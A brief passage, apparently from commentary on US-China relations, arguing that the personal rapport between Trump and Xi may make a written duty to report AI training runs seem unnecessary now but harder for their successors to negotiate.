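Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times. Such confidence may make a written duty to report training runs seem unnecessary now. Their successors might need that duty more but find it harder to negotiate because they have less goodwill.
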